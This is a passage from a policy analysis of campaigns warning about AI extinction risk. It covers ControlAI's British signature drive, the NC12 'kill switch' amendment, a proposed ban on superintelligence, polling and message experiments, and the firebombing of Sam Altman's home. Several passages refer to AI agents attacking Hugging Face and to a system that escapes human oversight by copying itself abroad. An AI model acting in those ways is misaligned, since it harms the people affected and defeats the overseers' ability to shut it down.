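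The same reasoning applies inside a parliament, where an MP who is willing to talk about extinction but afraid of looking foolish alone can look at the list of colleagues who have already signed. Over a year, the success rate of ControlAI's briefings rose from about a third in May 2025 to nearly half, as one would expect if the list reassured people. But the rise could also have come from the advisers' extra year of practice or from AI being in the news throughout.

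Assurance stops working, though, if racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because officials have learned how powerful superintelligence would be. Racing is then worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint. Even a country that is certain of its rival's restraint should race, so a treaty or public statement will help only if it changes the payoffs. If officials instead come to think that racing alone pays only 2, because the winner would probably lose control of what it built, restraint is the better choice when there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will restrain itself.

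A warning therefore has to make racing seem less worthwhile, as well as reach more people. Hunt, a Labour peer, tried to do this in February 2026 in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He admitted that major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage, but argued that they could lose control of their own military systems, which no nation wants.

ControlAI's statement is less clear on this point, since a reader could take the threat to national security to be a superintelligence built by someone else. British politicians do not seem to have read it that way. The proposals that followed were for emergency shutdown powers, a ban and a treaty, not for a British project to build superintelligence first. This is some evidence against the fear that politicians who hear such warnings will notice only the power that superintelligence would offer. It is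 weaker evidence about the United States, because Britain has little chance of winning the race and so gives up less by opposing it. British signatures also do little to convince Washington or Beijing that the other will show restraint.

### Counting signatures

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three advisers, in a group of nine to fifteen staff, had done most of the work. They had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

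These figures come from an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The evaluators declared this conflict of interest and asked readers for criticism. They concluded that the campaign was among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics and that donors should give it more money.

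If each of the 160 meetings was with a different politician, a 48.5% success rate would yield about 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the signatories must have signed without a meeting or before one began. ControlAI's British supporters had sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but the evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to them. Personal contact with ControlAI's staff seems to have worked far better than mass email.

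The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns, but its totals mix MPs with peers and members of devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs makes the comparison fairer. The three other campaigns below are Zero Hour, which wants a new climate and nature law; the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership; and the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a binding climate law.

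| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | about 46 | 16 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 192 | about 66 | about 3 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | 87 | 12 | about 7 | 3–5 |
| Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 | 42 | about 10 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It also recruited fewer MPs per parliamentary worker than either campaign. If peers are included, ControlAI gained nearly six signatories a month, compared with about four for Zero Hour. But peers don't answer to voters, and the Commons usually gets its way when the two houses disagree.

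The other campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started, and Zero Hour has about 75,000 registered supporters. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, 61% public support for a referendum before it began, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, which MPs can sign very easily. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and a subject that most politicians had never heard of.

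The numbers suggest that a few strangers speaking plainly about extinction can recruit MPs about as quickly as a good campaign on a familiar issue. They do not show that ControlAI was exceptionally fast or efficient, but the more modest finding is probably more important. It is strong evidence against the prediction, which Alfour attributes to experts, that politicians would not listen.

The timing also makes it easier than usual to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of events. All 125 politicians had signed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack can't explain their signatures. Many first heard about superintelligence from the people who asked them to sign. ControlAI could have produced better evidence by contacting politicians in random order and comparing those it had reached with those still waiting. Without such a comparison, nobody knows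 how many would have supported some statement on AI without a briefing.

### Signatures and priorities

A critic who read Alfour's essay doubted that the signatures meant much. ControlAI had 112 at the time, 35 of them from MPs. The critic picked five of these MPs at random and searched for their statements on AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence and the need for international cooperation, though even he did not seem to treat AI as one of his main concerns. For the other four, the critic found nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. The critic guessed that no MP put an AI takeover among their top five issues.

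The critic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion that February on the dangers of chatbots, especially for children. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign almost anything critical of AI. Five MPs are a small sample, and a web search misses what people say in private meetings, but the critic is right to ask about salience, because a politician can sincerely agree that extinction would be terrible and then spend the week on hospital waiting lists.

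ControlAI could point to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. The critic replied that the Lords debate several subjects every working day. The debates put the argument on the parliamentary record and required a minister to listen, but they did not commit the government to anything.

Alfour's defenders answered that he had only set out to show that the direct approach could work at all. That reply would be fair if he had claimed nothing more, but he also argued that people who pursue smaller measures, such as better testing of AI models, have been avoiding an approach that works. To show that, he would need evidence that his approach leads to better policy than theirs, which signatures do not provide.

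According to the evaluation by lgonza, official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, while ControlAI had about one. At the science and technology department, industry had nearly nine times as many meetings as everyone else. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, more than all the non-industry groups combined.

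The comparison is uneven, as the evaluators acknowledge, because ControlAI mostly visits backbenchers, who hold no government post. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet companies that may build a data centre. Still, the British government controls most of the Commons' time and can usually defeat a proposal it dislikes, so 46 MPs out of 650 can embarrass a minister but cannot pass a law that the minister opposes.

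### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. According to ControlAI (2026), by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all and staff from more than 90 US congressional offices. It had one employee in Canada and one in Germany. The Canadian adviser met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months.

ControlAI also says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses it lists include Malo Bourgon of MIRI, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI institute, and ControlAI's own staff. Most of them were already campaigning for strict limits on AI. The hearings gave Canadian legislators a much fuller account of the danger than one briefing could, and they suggest that the method can work outside Britain. But they were an early step, and legislators who hear mainly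 from one side have not yet had to weigh its case against the objections.

In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress by May 2026 with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group then shared a draft bill with offices of both parties. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence. Republicans may find this easier to support than the pause on all advanced AI proposed by Sanders and his House ally Greg Casar. Their bills were still in committee in November, The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

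### The kill switch

The first attempt to turn the British signatures into law was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs backed it, including the Conservative former science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

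The text of the amendment, known as NC12, is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed the government to make regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks included large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

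Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament, with reasons, within a week of ordering a shutdown. The government would also have had to report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems able to "escape human oversight". The amendment named superintelligent AI among these causes but did not mention extinction.

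NC12 resembled a small national version of the off switch that Barnett and Scher want governments to build before they need it. Miotti argued that NC12 would help if someone used a British data centre for cyberattacks or developed superintelligence on British soil. But most frontier models are trained and run outside Britain, and a system that can escape human oversight might copy itself abroad before a minister used the switch.

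The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. MPs rejected all three amendments they voted on, which dealt with foreign technology, hostile states and the sharing of information with foreign courts. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists those votes but none on NC12, and the bill passed to the Lords without it. The debate therefore did not show how many of ControlAI's signatories would vote against the government over NC12.

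After the Hugging Face attack, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected this version too. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), officials said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere. Their objection holds for a superintelligence in an American data centre, but it is weaker against a switch for systems running in Britain, because such a switch could at least limit some attacks.

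On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose was to find out how AI causes security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and talks with industry. That same month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) described a new government clause that would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

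Such powers would go well beyond the voluntary testing that Britain has relied on since 2023. ControlAI's supporters had argued for months that the cybersecurity bill should cover dangerous AI, which may have made it easier for ministers to add something to the bill. But the government had rejected the version they wanted, and the attacks by AI agents that summer gave it an obvious reason to act even without their campaign.

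### The ban and the missing bill

On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a much bolder proposal, a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or sideline human authorities. Developers may not know that a system can do this until they have built it, so the ban would depend heavily on another part of the bill, which would have the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence.

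Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists among them 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. The letter is better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement because it endorsed a particular bill that the government opposed. It had about three-quarters as many signatories as the milder statement, which 93 parliamentarians at Westminster had signed by May. But by September the Hugging Face attack was widely known, and Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, so the briefings explain only part of the letter's support.

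The government said that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without government support. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, this one was unlikely to get much further. Legislators often use such bills to draw attention to an issue, as this one did.

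The 125 signatories had asked for a less ambitious measure, and they did not get that either. Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill to create the binding rules that Labour had promised, and Burnham's had not introduced one by autumn 2026. Peers complained about the delay, and Parliament's human rights committee called for an AI bill. In almost two years, the campaign had won attention and stated support, but the government had not changed its position on the one measure the statement called for.

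Burnham did start to speak differently. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be Britain's main goal when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, so ControlAI and its allies may have influenced his G20 plans.

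Burnham gave other reasons. Britain's AI institute had told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and he thought recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. He also revealed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the department that pays welfare benefits. Those reasons would probably have been enough for a prime minister to take up the subject even without a letter from backbenchers. Burnham spoke of keeping humans in control at every level of AI development, which is much weaker than the ban the letter's signatories wanted.

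## Public opinion and tests of the extinction message

Voters hear about AI extinction from a headline, a video or a politician, rather than in a 45-minute briefing with time for questions, and often hear somebody else call it nonsense soon afterwards. Research on how they respond seems contradictory. In a September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Yet that summer some campaigners were citing a survey in which concern about losing control of AI had nearly halved in two years.

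### Why the polls disagree

Politico commissioned the 63% poll from Public First, a London research firm unconnected with the American campaign network of the same name. The firm questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put the subject in the news. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted all three groups as afraid, but people can see a moderate risk without worrying much about it. The first two groups total 37%.

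Other pollsters' results range from 9% to 73%, with the highest figure coming from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) began a series on whether AI would end the human race, and YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with almost the same wording. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) describes a think tank's survey that asked people to name likely causes of extinction without giving them a list. The magazine The Argument asked voters how likely extinction was, and Jain (2026) reports the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

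| Poll | People asked | Question (pollsters' own words in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | The same | 43% |
| MarketingProfs, November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Almost the same | 36% |
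| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | British adults | Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? | 9% named AI |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How large is the risk of AI destroying humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

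Much of the variation comes from differences between the questions. People can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, so their answers to a question about concern reflect both how likely they think extinction is and how bad they think it would be. Jain's question was about probability alone and got a much lower figure. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially" be a threat, which is easy to agree with. The British respondents had to think of AI themselves, and far more of them thought of climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%). The same person could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned, tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was unlikely and never mention AI to Rethink Priorities.

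The reported halving is harder to explain. Campaigners cite the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, for the claim that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. But that November, Trippenbach and Scala, who work for Seismic, and their colleagues wrote in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%, citing Seismic's 2025 report and British government research from 2023. *On the Razor's Edge*, Seismic's press release, also described concern about AI as on the verge of reaching the mainstream.

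The two claims cannot both be true of the same question. The 67% and the 36% most likely came from surveys with different wording or in different countries, which would make the fall meaningless. In any case, a survey from June 2025 cannot show how people felt after the events of 2026, so it does not contradict the Politico poll.

There was probably a real but smaller decline in concern after 2023. In the American series, which kept nearly the same wording, concern fell from 46% to 36% in about 20 months. This may simply reflect the open letters and the Bletchley summit dropping out of the news. It also fits 2023 warnings that useful products would make the public relax, but an early YouGov survey found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The decline did not last, and by September 2026 concern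 was above 36% among both liberals and conservatives.

Americans' views of AI in their own lives soured at a different time, mostly before the loudest warnings. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after a summer of rogue agents and public resignations, the figure was 53%.

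### Worry without priority

Voters in Jain's poll who expected AI to cause extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue. Although 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected it.

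Some of them may not have meant it, since saying that doom is likely commits them to nothing. Others may have meant it but thought that voting wouldn't help. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that the task was to persuade people "that they can make a difference," not that superintelligence is bad.

Salience seems to have risen during 2026, though no pollster asked the same question throughout. In Seismic's survey the year before, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in June 2026, just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. In November's exit polls, 56% of American voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor. That also suggests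 a rise from Jain's 6%, though it is much easier to call an issue a major factor than to put it in your top two.

Month-to-month changes were smaller. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With a sample of that size, a three-point change could easily be chance.

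The September polls were more consistent about what people wanted done. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans wanted AI development to slow but not stop. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. But according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an account of the poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, the pause option also included the claim that AI was already good enough, which may have raised support for it.

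These results count against the fear that warning the public about AI will make people want their country to race. Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries, and people chose safety by 73% to 23%. They did so at a time when executives and presidents were often talking about the power of AI. Officials may reason differently, and a real Chinese breakthrough could change voters' minds.

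However, the public's main fear differs somewhat from the one Soares and Yudkowsky describe. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse by people could reasonably want trustworthy people to control a superintelligence, but Soares and Yudkowsky warn that nobody could control one.

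### Are the parties splitting?

Until recently, Democrats and Republicans in the US hardly differed in their concern about AI. In a 2023 poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65%, including a majority in each party, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

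The gap between liberals and conservatives has since widened. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity; in September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In a poll for The Economist that month, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

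Liberals had become much more worried since 2023, while conservatives were about as worried as before despite the same news. President Trump's dismissal of the alarm may have offset a rise in worry among conservatives. If so, this is how the party split that opponents of open engagement fear would begin. Part of the gap may also reflect general attitudes to technology. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, in a question that did not name AI.

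Voters were still only partly divided along party lines in September. In the Politico poll, about seven in ten of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and six in ten of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of extinction. Even Trump's voters preferred pausing AI development to continuing it, by 44% to 40%.

Some conservatives are trying to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan cause. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the Republican organisers Brendan and Randan Steinhauser described recruiting parents and religious leaders to support limits on AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who once managed a Senate campaign in Texas, cited Governor Ron DeSantis and Senator Josh Hawley as evidence that the party could still come to support such limits. Shapira had recently announced that he was a Republican because he saw AI safety becoming a Democratic cause. The organisers' task became harder after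 the November election, in which Democrats campaigned against technology billionaires.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have said since 2023 that they distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

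The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

Critics could still be right that extinction warnings crowd out other AI issues in institutions, which an experiment on individual readers cannot measure. A newspaper has one front page and a legislature has limited committee time, so a summit about extinction may well displace one about welfare algorithms, even if voters remain as worried about both as before.

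### What moves people to act

Messages about extinction do badly when researchers test which messages make people want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the themes with the greatest potential to mobilise them, and extinction came last in every demographic group.

They suggest three psychological barriers. People push away reminders of their own death, and some cling harder to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself sounds absurd. Finally, people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, such as losing a child, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and the Bletchley summit, then rose in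 August 2025 when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

The search data are suggestive, but the psychological claim is less well supported. A large replication project failed to reproduce one of the best-known findings about reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised people. They say viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, the barrier is a lack of familiar examples, which events can supply. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months after the paper came out, so people who hear the warning now can connect it to at least one real incident.

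A larger British test gave similar results for extinction. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, had sought funding for message experiments in Britain and the United States. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about a harm from AI and answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index comparing the messages with one another, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The extinction score doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

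Extinction was the worst-performing message in both tests, but the best message differed between them. Jobs did very well in one and only moderately in the other, perhaps because the researchers used different wording or measured different things. Campaigners should therefore be cautious about designing a movement around whichever theme won. Both tests took place before the summer of 2026, and nobody knows whether extinction would still come last.

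Such experiments have deeper limits. Participants are paid to read a message and answer questions minutes later. Outside the experiment, they would have to notice the message first, and would then hear replies from companies, party leaders and friends. Signing a petition takes seconds, and the researchers did not follow people long enough to learn who joined a group, gave money or changed their vote. Years of exposure could also have a different effect from a single reading, by making the idea either familiar or boring.

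An average result can also hide the people who matter most to a new movement. Sherman was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Randan Steinhauser says she wanted to shout from the rooftops once she learned that people might lose control of superintelligence. A message that doesn't move 99 people out of 100 but turns the other into a full-time organiser will do badly in an experiment and may still be worth sending. Two examples can't show that the extinction message does this more often than other messages, but the experiments weren't designed to detect it.

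The tests also do not show what people are mobilising for. Someone who signs because data centres use too much water may be satisfied with a rule about water. Soares's point that other measures do little about superintelligence applies no matter how many people the substitute message attracts.

### A book and a statement

Two campaigns in the autumn of 2025 took the extinction message directly to the public. One was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which came out in September and became a bestseller. Its endorsements came from well outside the AI safety community. On the book's website, Soares quotes Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and several former national-security officials. One of those officials, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, doubted that AI would lead to extinction but thought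 the book's proposals deserved serious consideration.

The website also lists politicians' remarks about superintelligence as a sign that plain speaking was working. But those remarks date from the summer of 2025, before the book was on sale, so the book can't have caused them. Senator Sanders is a more plausible example of its influence. Transformer reports that he met both authors at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and he later proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders has spent his career opposing the power of billionaires, so he needed little encouragement to confront AI companies, but the ban he proposed is very close to what his hosts had asked for.

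The other campaign was the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban. More than 134,000 people from across politics have signed it, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Because people choose to sign, the total reflects how well the organisers reached sympathisers rather than how many people they persuaded.

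The Future of Life Institute also had its own poll, for which Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The institute reported that two-thirds of them thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That condition encourages people to agree, since few would expect good results from a dangerous technology without safeguards. The poll also ended more than two weeks before the statement appeared, so it cannot show the statement's effect.

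Neither campaign had made AI a leading political issue by June 2026, when only 6% of voters ranked it among their top two issues. The Statement gave legislators a ready-made demand with famous supporters on both left and right, and legislators in Britain and the United States have since proposed bans. However, the agents' attack on Hugging Face and the resignations happened in between, and may have prompted those proposals instead. The measurable results of the two campaigns are copies sold, signatures and a few influential meetings. There is no good evidence that either campaign changed public opinion for long.

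### Joining other people's campaigns

If warnings about extinction don't bring people to town halls, those who fear it could join campaigns that already do, such as those against data centres. By spring 2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were opposing data centres. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a data centre gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. Only about half came from PauseAI, and the rest were with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harm AI already does.

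Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for a group called Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money without allies who have power of their own. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres symptoms of a single disease, in which a few unaccountable billionaires control a technology that affects everyone. There are plenty of potential allies. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of AI. But one reader in an online discussion, who thought the extinction argument was wrong, said they would never join a movement devoted solely to it, though they would join one against the harm they could already see.

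Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a mass movement would be a mistake. He expects that a campaign trying to address everyone's complaints would drop extinction first, because popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could ruin both. Shapira, who shares the fear of extinction, doubted that incremental laws and data-centre protests would lead to limits on superintelligence in time.

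The alliance could also be weaker than it looks. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centres are separate sentiments about the same technology. Opposition to data centres also differs by party. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 57% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. A campaign that adopts the issue to broaden its support could hasten the party split.

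Supporters of coalitions answer that laws can come to cover more than the complaints that led to them. Public anger over a teenager's death did much to bring about Britain's Online Safety Act, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. That extension is a useful precedent for giving a regulator more products to oversee, but a weak one for stopping companies from building something, which the Act was never meant to do.

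Much therefore depends on what the allies ask for. Compulsory outside testing before a model's release would help both parents worried about chatbots and people worried about extinction, while a cap on a data centre's water use would help only its neighbours. The honesty objection also has less force when campaigners ally openly than when they hide their concern about extinction behind another issue. PauseAI marched beside Pull the Plug under its own name, and nobody had to pretend about their main worry. Leicht's prediction that the extinction demand would be dropped first is harder to answer, since the tests suggest that most of the other marchers would not mind losing it.

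### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where they say he was trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about death and the existential risks of AI, and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

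PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety quickly condemned it too. Much of the celebration came from outside that community. Some social media users joked about the attack or asked how to contribute to the suspect's bail, much as others had cheered the killing of a health-insurance executive in 2024. Within two days, police arrested two more people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

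The argument that alarm contributes to violence is that a young man who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that burning down a house is the lesser evil. Careless language could make this more likely. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

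Transformer notes that climate campaigners have told the public for decades that civilisation is at stake, without prompting the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. It suggests that political organisation may prevent violence by giving frightened people something else to do. That is plausible but unproven, and if the allegations are true, contact with PauseAI did not prevent the suspect from turning to violence. One attack cannot show how often alarm leads to violence. Campaigners' silence would not remove the alarm either, because Altman and other AI executives have also warned the public about extinction.

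Experiments on other movements give some idea of how extremists affect their allies. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about another group in the same movement that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

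That last result weakens the case that calling for a total ban will make modest bills look moderate. The experiment also gives no reason to think that AI safety groups gained from the attack. Any benefit to moderates depends on the public seeing them as separate from the radicals, and opponents can easily blur the two because the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server. Neither study was about AI or tracked the public's reaction to a real attempt on someone's life.

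## Washington after the insiders' warnings, July to December 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to prepare ways to slow AI down. They did not mention extinction. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Legislators reacted much more strongly to the resignation than to the employees' request. By early December, dozens of them had called for new rules and two leading companies had delayed some of their work, but Congress had not passed a law on extinction risk.

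### A careful letter and a blunt resignation

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared the week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the whole field, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

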